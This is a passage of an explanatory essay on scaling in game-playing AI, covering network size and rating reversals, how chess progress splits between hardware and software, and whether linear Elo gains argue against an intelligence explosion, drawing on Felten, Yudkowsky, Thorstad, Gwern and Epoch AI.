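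Their size rule could explain the flat tails of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. If it applied to Go and chess, DeepMind's networks were up to a hundred times too small for their training compute, and larger ones would have kept improving for longer. It may not apply, because those games are far more complex and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also has an advantage under a time limit, because it can search more positions. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four player the same compute per move, larger networks were better only up to a certain size.

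### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, the larger networks ended up weaker than the medium-sized ones. A limit on how well the game can be played cannot explain this, because a large network can represent everything a smaller one can. In 2022 Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was the way the program encoded the board. In 2024 they found the same reversal in checkers and offered another explanation, based on how often each position occurs in practice games.

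In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions are openings, because games branch out from the same starting point. In Oware and checkers, pieces also leave the board during play, so many games finish in the same few nearly empty positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two opposing kings on a checkers board. In Oware, the most common positions are all openings, but more than 80% of those ranked from about 160th onwards come from the end of the game.

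Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks judged endings better and openings worse. The largest network judged openings fairly well early in training and then got worse at them, while it kept improving at endings. The gain is worth less than the loss, because even a short search can solve most endings, whereas good opening play depends on what the network has learned. Neumann and Gros think openings are easier to forget because their likely result changes as the players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game stays the same throughout training.

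The forgetting is visible in the data, but its cause is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from training did not stop it, and the evidence is weaker for checkers, where endings become common more gradually. Oware players trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the point of reversal depends partly on the training method. Chess and Go games usually end with many pieces still on the board, so the same problem may not occur in those games.

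### Ratings for tasks with one player

A rating requires opponents, but many learning programs work alone and collect a reward. Researchers usually report the average reward, which is hard to extrapolate. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that designers often set rewards by rough judgement, so the average may jump or stall while the program learns steadily.

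The Google DeepMind researchers therefore turned two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, into simulated contests. They set aside 1,024 generated levels of each game and had every trained program play all of them. For each pair of programs, the one with the higher reward on a level won that contest, and equal rewards counted as a draw. They then fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results, with the rating of random play set to zero. Because only the order of the two rewards matters, doubling every reward would not change the ratings.

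| Game | Points per tenfold increase in training compute | Power of compute | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 151 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 66 |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 45 |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 73 |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 67 |

The Oware figure is the least reliable because the large Oware networks trained badly. The Starpilot and Craftax figures are close to the Connect Four figure and to the 0.6 for historical chess, but the contests are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence.

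Zheng and colleagues fitted their lines to runs of up to 10^17 calculations and tested them on larger runs. At ten times that compute, the predicted rating was 41 points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. Predictions of average reward were less accurate in both games, and in Craftax a straight line did not fit average reward even in the smaller runs. At a hundred times the original compute, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games.

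Ratings rose less over the last tenfold increase in compute than those errors suggest. Between the runs at ten and a hundred times the compute, programs with the network size that the law recommended gained about 210 points in Starpilot, where the fitted slope predicts 241, and about 123 in Craftax, where it predicts 224. One step is too little evidence that the Craftax line is bending, but it is a reason not to extend the line much further.

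A smaller version of the reversal seen in Oware also occurred in Craftax. At one stage of training, a smaller network overtook a larger one, but the larger one later regained its lead. The researchers think this happened when the programs learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies on the way. Replacing one skill with another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

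The conversion to ratings ignores the margin of victory. If one program always earns 31 on a level and another always earns 30, the first wins every contest and no finite rating gap fits, although their averages differ by only about 3%. If both programs' rewards varied widely from level to level, the same difference in averages might correspond to only a few rating points. The slope therefore depends partly on how consistent the programs are. The fit also assumes that rating gaps add up. Cycles can break that assumption even though the programs never interact, because different programs can do well on different levels.

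The ratings also apply only within the group of programs compared, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings have no direct meaning in terms of the task. The largest Craftax program was rated 2186, which does not show how much of the game it had mastered. Its benchmark score was 54.0%, compared with the previous published best of 20.6%, and it had trained on 135 billion frames of the game rather than 4 billion.

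## How to separate hardware gains from software gains

Chess programs and the computers they ran on improved together, so a rise in ratings does not show how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by fitting a line through the historical record and by running programs on computers from a different decade.

### Sixty years of programs on one line

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted such a line in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. (Neil Thompson is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) They collected chess programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. They used games against people up to 2006, and games between programs at the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They measured compute in positions examined per second. On average, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and compute grew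 by 38% a year.

In the regression on 31 programs, a tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more rating points. Dividing 242 by 400 gives the power of about 0.6 used in the comparison with Hex. Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The remaining 12% includes the effect of software that improved independently of compute.

The yearly figures give nearly the same split. Compute growth of 38% a year is 0.14 orders of magnitude, which at 242 points per order of magnitude comes to about 34 points. Compute would then account for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, or 90%.

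For Go, Thompson and colleagues had to estimate the ratings. They worked out each program's rank from its human opponent's rank and the handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places before the game starts. They then converted the program's rank to a rating with the European Go Federation's table. The regression starts in 1990 because little is known about the computers that ran early Go programs. It gives a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as for chess, but compute accounts for only 49% of the variation.

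In Go, too, the percentage of variation explained by compute differs from compute's share of the progress. Compute for Go grew by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, which at 246 points per order of magnitude gives about 71 points a year. Ratings rose by 84 points a year, though that average goes back to the 1970s. By this calculation, compute produced about 85% of the gain, not 49%. The 49% measures how closely the programs' ratings follow the line, and Go programs typically missed it by about 400 points, compared with 180 for chess.

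### Why the slope does not settle the cause

Software improved over the same years as hardware, so the slope of ratings against compute may include the effect of both. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds only 120 points when the software stays the same, and better software adds 17 points a year on any computer. If compute grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, hardware adds 16.8 points a year and the total gain is 33.8. The measured slope is then 33.8 / 0.14, or about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute. The points lie exactly on a line, so compute statistically accounts for 100% of the variation in ratings, even though software produced half of the gain.

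Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading of their regression with outside evidence. Engineers in these fields run experiments in which more compute improves the results, and the machines' owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them if it didn't. They concede that the experimental evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on chess computers fell and there was less pressure to show that more compute was worth buying. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't show that a tenfold increase adds 242 points rather than 120.

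The slope is equivalent to 73 points per doubling, close to the old rule of 50 to 70. This only weakly supports the rule, because the controlled gains in earlier sections ranged from less than 20 to about 300 points per doubling, depending on the engine and the starting compute.

Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in rating with changes in compute, which removes the trend the two have in common. The chess slope fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% range from about −17 to 203, and compute accounted for only 3% of the variation. The Go slope held up better, at 209. They point out that this check is demanding, because programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. The chess result is also so noisy that it is poor evidence for or against the original slope. Its typical error is 1,767 points, more than the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster.

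### New programs on old computers

A more direct approach is to run programs on computers from a different era. In a forum thread, *Hardware vs Software*, one contributor thought there was little to argue about. He expected modern programs to be hundreds of rating points weaker on old machines, and better software to be worth perhaps a couple of hundred, which would make hardware by far the larger cause.

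Hippke (2020) tried a version of this in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Hardware overhang is the extra performance that better software could get from existing computers. It matters to AI forecasters because a large overhang would let a new program improve suddenly without faster chips.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, released in 2016, which still had a hand-written evaluation. He ran about 10,000 games between the engine, slower versions of it and a series of older engines. To imitate slower computers, he limited the number of nodes the engine could search. He used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and each speed to a year.

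Stockfish 8, released in 2016, had a rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware. With the compute of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a desktop processor from 1997, it had a rating of about 3000. Its rating fell to 2850, roughly Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, released in 1994, runs 70 million. A desktop computer from 1994 could therefore have played at Kasparov's level with Stockfish 8, three years before Deep Blue beat him using 480 special-purpose chips.

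Hippke estimated the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The overhang was smaller on even older machines, because a very slow computer can do little with any program. The neural-network engine Lc0 needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 points on an old processor. Some old computers might not be able to run such a network.

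### How far to trust the old-hardware result

Hippke's first test was hard to check because he had not published his raw data. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. He asked for raw data, instructions others could follow, controls for memory and endgame tables, and a test of old engines on new hardware.

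Hippke repeated the old-hardware test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time including his commands and a table of results. He started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, at 17.5 million nodes per move, and subtracted the points it lost with each halving of compute. The rating was 3097 at 546,000 nodes per move, 2977 at 137,000 and 2802 at 68,000. He now dated Kasparov's level to the hardware of 1997 rather than 1994. Programs running on ordinary desktops had actually reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was still roughly ten years.

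Hippke's figures do not clearly support the later date. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 on which Stockfish 8 searched 6,200 nodes per second. At the 22.5 seconds per move of his reference games, that is about 140,000 nodes per move, and his table puts this near 2980 points. Kasparov's level would then have been within reach by 1995, and even earlier in games with more time per move. Hippke allows an error of "a factor of a few" in matching search speeds to years before 2000. The conclusion that good software was worth many years of hardware progress is more reliable than any particular date.

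The ratings are uncertain too. His table compares ratings from an engine list with Kasparov's human rating, and the two scales may not be aligned. Near Kasparov's level, each halving of compute lowered the rating by 53 to 175 points, so a mismatch of 100 points would change the required compute by a factor of about two. The games between Stockfish 8 and its slower copies also probably exaggerated the rating gaps between them. If so, the engine's ratings on old computers would be higher than the table suggests, and the overhang would be larger.

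A more specific objection is that Hippke kept memory constant, although old computers had much less of it. A commenter in Christiano's discussion pointed out that modern engines use very large hash tables. The effect is probably small for Stockfish 8. Hippke estimated that the size of the table changes the rating by only a few points, and even the 21-point loss in the Stockfish project's tests is smaller than the loss from halving the compute in this range. The objection is much stronger for newer versions of Stockfish, because their neural network needs more memory than a 1997 computer had, according to a comment in the same discussion.

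Hippke also ran Stockfish 8 without modifying it. He thinks adapting it to an old processor might make it a few times more efficient, which would increase the overhang further.

### Old programs on new computers

The opposite test runs an old program on a modern computer. Hippke describes his attempts at this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He and Christiano both wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but the early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a series that had won a world computer championship in 1992. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish.

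Because Stockfish won every game, the match gives only a minimum for the rating gap. If the games were independent, Stockfish's lead was probably more than 1,000 points. But Hippke used no opening book, so some of the games may have repeated others. Measuring the gap properly would have taken weeks on an ordinary computer.

Together, the two kinds of test fill three of the four places in a table of programs and computers:

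| | Desktop computer of the 1990s | Desktop computer of about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | Not measured (lost all 1,000 games) |
| Stockfish 8 | 2850 to 3000 | About 3400 |

In the first column, better software adds about 435 to 585 points. In the second row, better hardware adds about 400 to 550. The forum contributor was right that modern programs lose hundreds of points on old machines, but he seems to have underestimated the gain from software. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different lists. Hardware also accounts for some of the difference in the first column, since Rebel was rated on a 90 MHz Pentium, which is slower than the 1997 computer used for the 3000 figure.

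The missing test of an old program on a modern computer matters because the split between hardware and software gains can depend on which is upgraded first, even though both orders end at the same rating. If the old program gained only 200 points from the modern computer, upgrading the hardware first would credit hardware with 200 points and software with nearly 800.

Hippke got a usable result by comparing versions from a shorter period, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Affordable processors became about eight times as fast over those years, which raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is about half of the 379-point gap between the versions on CCRL's list and about 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish project's tests. Hippke therefore concluded that compute explained 30% to 50%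 of the progress and software the rest.

This probably gives hardware too much credit. Both gaps are between versions playing with about the same compute, so they already exclude the gain from faster processors. Total progress is therefore the gap plus the 189 points, and hardware's share is 33% with CCRL's figure or 23% with the Stockfish project's. Counting in doublings avoids choosing between the two lists. Hardware contributed three doublings and software was worth five, so hardware's share is 38%. Both the factor of 32 and the 189 points come from games of 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that such results would hold in longer games.

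### Why the two matches disagree

Even a perfect version of these experiments would not produce a single figure for software, because the gain from software depends on the computer it runs on. Christiano divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers tune an engine for the machines they have. A technique that helps only in long searches is useless on a slow computer, and a shortcut that helped a 1990s engine may weaken it when it can search a thousand times as many positions.

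He therefore proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to compete.

Christiano's hypothetical answers were 1% of the old hardware in the first match and 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. Software would then be worth a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, while the second also includes the new engine's better use of large amounts of compute. In practice, the second factor might be infinite. If an old engine gains 60 points from its next doubling of compute and 10% less from each one after that, it can never gain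 more than 600 points, so no amount of compute would close a larger gap.

The share of progress due to software also depends on how much the hardware improved, so neither factor gives that share by itself. If computers became 1,000 times as fast between the two engines, hardware would contribute three orders of magnitude. Software would contribute two orders of magnitude at the old level of play, or 40% of the total, and four at the new level, or 57%.

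The first match can also understate what programmers could do, since few of them still try to write the best engine for a 1990s computer. Other choices can overstate it. Christiano wanted to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluations if creating them took more compute than the old engine's programmers could have used. An engine that included them would keep some of the benefit of modern hardware even when run on an old computer. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 has this problem, because the newer version includes a trained neural network.

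The same difficulty appears in research on language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the measured rate of software progress depends on the amount of training compute and on the older method chosen for comparison. Developers who kept increasing their compute saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who trained small models gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may favour large training runs because developers were scaling up while they invented them. If compute stayed limited, researchers might instead find methods that improve small runs. In chess, the result of Christiano's first match would then depend partly on whether anyone has had a reason to improve software for slow computers.

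### How 12% and a thousandfold fit the same history

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) split the gains between hardware and software more evenly than Thompson and colleagues did. She estimated that chess programs had improved by around 50 points a year over four decades. She judged the evidence consistent with hardware producing about half of that improvement, but called the estimates "very noisy".

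Grace estimated the effect of hardware and subtracted it from the total. The change of computers on the Swedish list in 2008 shows how rough this method is. The average program gained 120 points from twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a move from 32-bit to 64-bit software. Grace attributed 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the cores and about 30 to the 64-bit software, which leaves between 0 and 30 points for the doubled speed. A forum rule she cites gives 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for each doubling of the processors. That adds up to 140 points before counting the 64-bit software, 20 more than the average program gained.

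She also had direct evidence that software mattered. On equivalent hardware, the 2006 engine Rybka 1.1 was about 200 points weaker than the later Rybka 4.1. She therefore doubted an older claim that each additional ply from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 had added 200 points, since that would mean software had made almost no progress in eleven years.

Hardware's share of the gains changes a lot with the inputs. If compute grows 38% a year, it doubles 0.46 times a year, which adds 23 to 33 points a year at 50 to 70 points per doubling. That is 46% to 65% of Grace's 50 points a year, but 62% to 87% of the 37.6 points a year in Thompson and colleagues' longer record.

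Thompson and colleagues' 12% and Hippke's two to three orders of magnitude seem to differ more than any of these estimates. They would contradict each other if the 12% were really software's contribution. A slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute leaves 3.7 points a year for software, or 74 points over twenty years. Doubling compute would gain as much, and Hippke's estimate is equivalent to multiplying it by 100 to 1,000.

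The invented history from earlier in this section can produce both figures. In that history, each tenfold increase in compute added 120 points, and software added 17 points a year. Over twenty years, software added 340 points. Getting the same gain from hardware would take 340/120 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute, a factor of nearly 700. Yet a regression on the same programs attributes all of the progress to compute. With some random variation between programs, the regression could easily leave 12% unexplained, and that 12% would come from the random variation rather than the software.

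The two methods also treat adaptation differently. Thompson and colleagues say their estimate for compute implicitly includes the changes to algorithms needed to use it, while Christiano's second match counts those changes as software. The invented history has no adaptation. In it, hardware and software each add about 17 points a year, the even split that Grace considered plausible for chess.

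## Whether a straight rating line means slow growth in intelligence

Over six decades, chess programs gained about 37.6 rating points a year while their compute grew by 38% a year. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line while inputs grew exponentially, however we divide the credit between hardware and software. In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Edward Felten, a computer scientist at the university, used a similar line to argue against an intelligence explosion. This is the idea that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

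### Felten's argument, step by step

Felten was answering a claim the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Felten had already ruled out literally infinite growth, so he considered exponential growth, which need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but slowly. Computing power grew ten-billion-fold over several decades, but its effect on society was gradual, because each doubling brought only a modest gain in things people value, such as health.

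His argument from chess has four steps:

1. The inputs to computer chess, both computing capacity and algorithms, improved exponentially from the 1980s onwards.
2. The ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line over the same period.
3. Elo is the natural measure of skill at chess, so exponential improvement in the inputs produced only linear improvement in the output.
4. Designing machines may be like chess, in which case an exponential rise in a machine's intelligence would make it only linearly better at designing its successor.

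Felten turned the last step into an equation, dI/dt = k log I, in which intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a long time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, for example, it grows 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line.

He found the fourth step very plausible from his knowledge of computational complexity theory, which studies how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He did not claim to have proved it. He concluded that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof.

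### The logarithm objection

Some readers objected to the third step because a rating is already a logarithm. A steady gain of 37.6 points a year therefore multiplies playing strength by 10^(37.6/400), or about 1.24, each year, which doubles it every 3.2 years.

Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He defined an alternative rating, ExpElo, by exponentiating the Elo rating, which makes it the same as playing strength. He agreed that ExpElo makes the same predictions as Elo and is equally sound mathematically. He also pointed out that, for any improving quantity, anyone can convert a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse. He therefore asked which measure best matches what people mean by skill. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the United States federation divides players into classes 200 points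 apart.

Neither reason is strong. Zermelo published his playing strengths three decades before Elo's ratings, so the exponentially growing measure is the older one. The evenly spaced classes show only that points are convenient for sorting players. The federation could mark the same class boundaries with strengths of 1, 3.2, 10 and 32, and no player would change class.

One commenter, Sami Liedes, argued that game results only put players in order, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth shows no general trend. Felten accepted that this was "arguably correct for chess" but thought other tasks had a natural measure, the error rate. Liedes slightly overstated his point, because results also show how often one player beats another. But Elo and ExpElo give the same frequencies, so the frequencies cannot help us choose between the two.

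### AlphaZero and falling error rates

Other readers thought AlphaZero, which DeepMind had announced a few weeks earlier, invalidated the argument. Felten guessed that AlphaZero's rating might be around 3500, compared with 3400 for Stockfish, and argued that both programs were close to perfect play.

Felten reasoned from a player's error rate, the share of positions in which the player chooses a move that is not optimal. With an error rate of 1% and fifty moves a game, a player makes one error every two games on average. Felten took this to mean that half the games contain no errors. The player would break even with a perfect opponent in those games and at worst lose all the others, for a score of at least 25% and a rating at most 200 points lower than the opponent's. This estimate was cautious, because if errors are independent, about 61% of games (0.99^50) contain none, which gives a score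 of at least 30% and a gap of at most 145 points.

Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of around 3600. At the historical pace of about 50 points a year, Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years, whether measured in Elo or ExpElo. Ratings on engine lists kept rising, but those lists are not aligned with Regan's scale, so the rise does not refute his estimate. Top engines also draw a large share of their games, as we would expect near a ceiling.

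In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considered tasks such as recognising faces, where the machine's error rate falls exponentially and the human rate stays the same. He gave every right answer one fixed value and every wrong answer a lower one. If people make errors 5% of the time, and a machine starts at 20% and halves its rate every two years, the machine is no use for the first four years. It delivers half of all the benefit it can ever bring within the next two years, and three quarters within the next four. Felten compared this curve to a single step up, with little change before or after.

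Felten acknowledged that better answers might help with other tasks, or that people might use more of them. One commenter replied that if machines suddenly passed human ability at many tasks, that could itself change human life forever. Another asked what tasks with a built-in limit could show about intelligence in general. The second criticism is more serious, since Felten's curve flattens only because of the measure he chose. The number of answers the machine gives per error doubles every two years throughout.

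### One record, three curves

The chess record can be plotted the same way. Suppose a program starts with the same rating as an opponent that never changes, then gains 37.6 points a year.

| Years | Rating lead | Ratio of playing strengths | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 376 | 8.7 | 0.897 |
| 20 | 752 | 76 | 0.987 |
| 30 | 1,128 | 661 | 0.998 |

The rating lead grows in a straight line, the ratio of strengths grows exponentially, and the expected score levels off. All three columns describe the same games, so "diminishing returns" and "exponential growth" are both fair descriptions of this record. The descriptions differ because they use different measures, and neither is a finding about chess itself.

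Even without the logarithm, playing strength does not grow in proportion to compute. In the regression on historical programs, it grew only as compute to the power of about 0.6. But this shortfall also depends on the choice of scale. If we raised strength to the power 1.65, the result would grow in proportion to compute and would predict every game just as well.

### When two developers compare themselves

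Whether a cheaper program appears to catch up with an expensive one can also depend on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Better chips and software increase the effective compute of both, but the first developer's grows faster. The researchers call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers on it eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

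They prove that a measure with a ceiling is always meek, provided it never falls as compute grows, because both developers approach the same limit and the gap between them disappears. For a measure without a ceiling, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. As long as its growth is reasonably regular, such a measure is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C and mighty if it grows as fast or faster.

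A short calculation shows why the boundary is at log log C, where C is compute. Suppose two developers multiply their compute by b and a each year, with b larger than a. After t years, the logarithms of their compute are t log b and t log a, each plus a constant, so the ratio of those logarithms approaches log b / log a. Taking a second logarithm turns this ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches a constant above zero. For growth of fourfold and twofold a year, the ratio approaches 2 and the gap approaches 0.69 in natural logarithms. A rating that rises with log C grows faster than log log C, and its gap in points widens every year.

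We can work through an example using the historical slope of 242 rating points per tenfold increase in compute. Two developers' systems start with the same rating as a fixed opponent. The first developer quadruples its compute every year, and the second doubles it.

| Years | First developer against the fixed opponent | Second developer against the fixed opponent | First developer against the second | Rating gap between them |
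|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 73 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 219 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 364 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 728 |

Against the fixed opponent, the first developer's advantage over the second grows to about 15 percentage points in the third year and shrinks to 1.5 by the tenth. But by the tenth year, the first developer's program scores 98.5% against the second's. The cheaper program is therefore enough for a customer who only needs to beat the fixed opponent and doesn't have to play against the first developer's program.

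The example assumes that the rating line stays straight while the first developer's compute grows a millionfold. In chess, draws and perfect play would probably bend the line before then, and the rating would have a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that draws matter. They also point out that a budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so programs that use little compute are already good enough for anyone who only wants to beat people.

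Felten's error rates can likewise be converted into a measure with no upper limit, the length of task a machine can complete. If a task consists of independent steps and a machine fails 1% of them, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a failure. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps, and further halvings would keep doubling it, even though the error rate can never fall below zero. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a measure according to how much each improvement is worth in practice.

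### How ability turns into research

Self-improvement depends on how much an improvement in a machine adds to its ability to make further improvements. Let C be the machine's capacity, defined as its compute multiplied by its software efficiency. Suppose its ability depends on capacity as in the chess regression, so its rating rises with log C and its strength with C^0.6. We still need to know how much new capacity a machine of a given ability can create each year.

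The table compares four possible answers. In each case capacity starts at 10 units and at first grows at a rate of one unit a year.

| Research output is proportional to | Growth of capacity is proportional to | Capacity after 40 years | Capacity after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | log C | 7 times the start | 9 times the start |
| Playing strength | C^0.6 | 11 times | 16 times |
| Strength to the power 5/3 | C | 55 times | 148 times |
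| Strength squared | C^1.2 | 3,125 times | Infinite |

The first row is Felten's equation. If capacity C grows at a rate proportional to C^p, it grows as a power of time when p is below 1 (T^2.5 for p = 0.6) and exponentially when p is exactly 1. When p is above 1, capacity becomes infinite after a finite time, though in reality some limit left out of the equation would slow growth before then.

The same chess results are compatible with all four rows. We can use them to estimate how skill depends on compute, but not how much research a given level of skill produces. Felten reaches his conclusion by assuming that each extra rating point adds the same amount of research output, and his critics would reach theirs by making a different assumption.

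Another problem with his version is that a rating has no natural zero. The first row assumes a rating of zero at one unit of capacity. If we added 1,000 points to every rating, capacity after 50 years would be about 6.5 times its starting value instead of 9 times. The T log T pattern still holds in the long run, but the forecast for the first decades depends on where we set zero.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested returns

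Five years before Felten's posts, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how large the returns on reinvested intelligence would be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists the competence of chess programs over time, Moore's law and human evolution among the evidence that people dispute. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove it wrong.

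Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. As Enrico Fermi's team gradually withdrew a control rod, the neutron count rose and levelled off several times. When k reached 1.0006, the count began doubling every two minutes instead of levelling off. Fermi could predict the change because he understood the atoms, whereas someone who only extended the earlier curve would have missed it. The reactor shows why a long straight line cannot rule out a threshold, though Yudkowsky warns that he does not mean it as an argument by analogy.

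One position he describes, the "intelligence fizzle", starts from much the same premise as Felten's. Investing work w in self-improvement returns only log(w). Investing that return along with the original work returns log(w + log(w)), and the returns soon stop changing. With a million units of work and logarithms to base 10, the first return is 6 units and the second is about 6.000003.

Felten's equation also uses a logarithm, but intelligence in it never stops growing, because each gain stays in the total and helps produce later gains. In the fizzle sequence, every round starts again from the original w. Logarithmic returns alone therefore don't determine whether growth stops, which also depends on whether gains accumulate.

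Yudkowsky describes an opposing argument from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more evolution. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

### Linear gains in other fields

Thorstad (2024) gives a philosophical version of the case against an explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He cites the study by Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He argues that in all five, exponential growth in compute led to linear gains at best. He invites defenders of an explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially.

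Playing strength in chess and Go is such a measure, since it grew exponentially while Elo ratings rose linearly. Thorstad has a better reply to this sort of answer than Felten's appeal to custom. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad argues that anyone who says computers became 33 million times more intelligent must explain what "intelligent" means and why so much more of it would greatly improve a machine's ability to design other machines. The same demand applies to both playing strength and Elo, so the linear rise in Elo is no better evidence against an intelligence explosion than the exponential growth in playing strength is for one.

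Thorstad makes a related criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one early success cannot show that such returns would continue. He adds that the example concerns design ability, which many people more intelligent than Turing may have lacked.

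Parts of his case do not depend on how skill is measured. Research gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because the industry greatly increased its research spending. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If a program spends a tenth of its time on something nobody can speed up, improving everything else can make it at most ten times faster.

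### What a small advantage is worth

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern replies to arguments about diminishing returns made by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, rather than to Felten. Naam reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than its intelligence, each generation will add less than the previous one. Gwern answers that this argument assumes a fixed amount of computation. The same relationship between difficulty and intelligence also shows how much computation each doubling of intelligence needs, and a machine that can obtain that much can keep improving.

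He also argues that a small advantage can have large consequences, using chess as an example. Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, would have an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. If it won 94% of its games, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation ignores draws and compares ratings from different pools, so the exact figures mean little, but a player with a moderate advantage in each game is nearly certain to win over repeated games.

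Gwern's example and Felten's equation could both be right, because the first is about the value of being ahead and the second is about how quickly a machine gets ahead. A program that was level with the world champion and gained 37.6 points a year would score about 90% against the same champion ten years later. Its growth would be linear by Felten's preferred measure, but human players would no longer be competitive after a decade.

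For this reason, Gwern thinks it matters less whether improvement accelerates forever than whether it stops above human level. He compares this to brains, where adding neurons also seems to bring diminishing returns. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and he doubts they are 113 times as smart, but only people have transformed the planet. The comparison supports his claim that gains in intelligence can have large consequences despite diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how fast machines could improve themselves.

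### Returns to research in Stockfish

Chess can provide more direct evidence about research, because the Stockfish project records the gains from its changes and the tests behind them. The research institute Epoch AI used these records to estimate how much extra research effort improves software. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains the methods.

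The calculation uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the software's efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ describes how much additional effort helps at any one time. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

If AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers did all the research, better software would let those computers do more of it, and E would rise in proportion to A. The growth rate would then be proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement would speed up the next if r were above 1, but progress would gradually slow if r were below 1.

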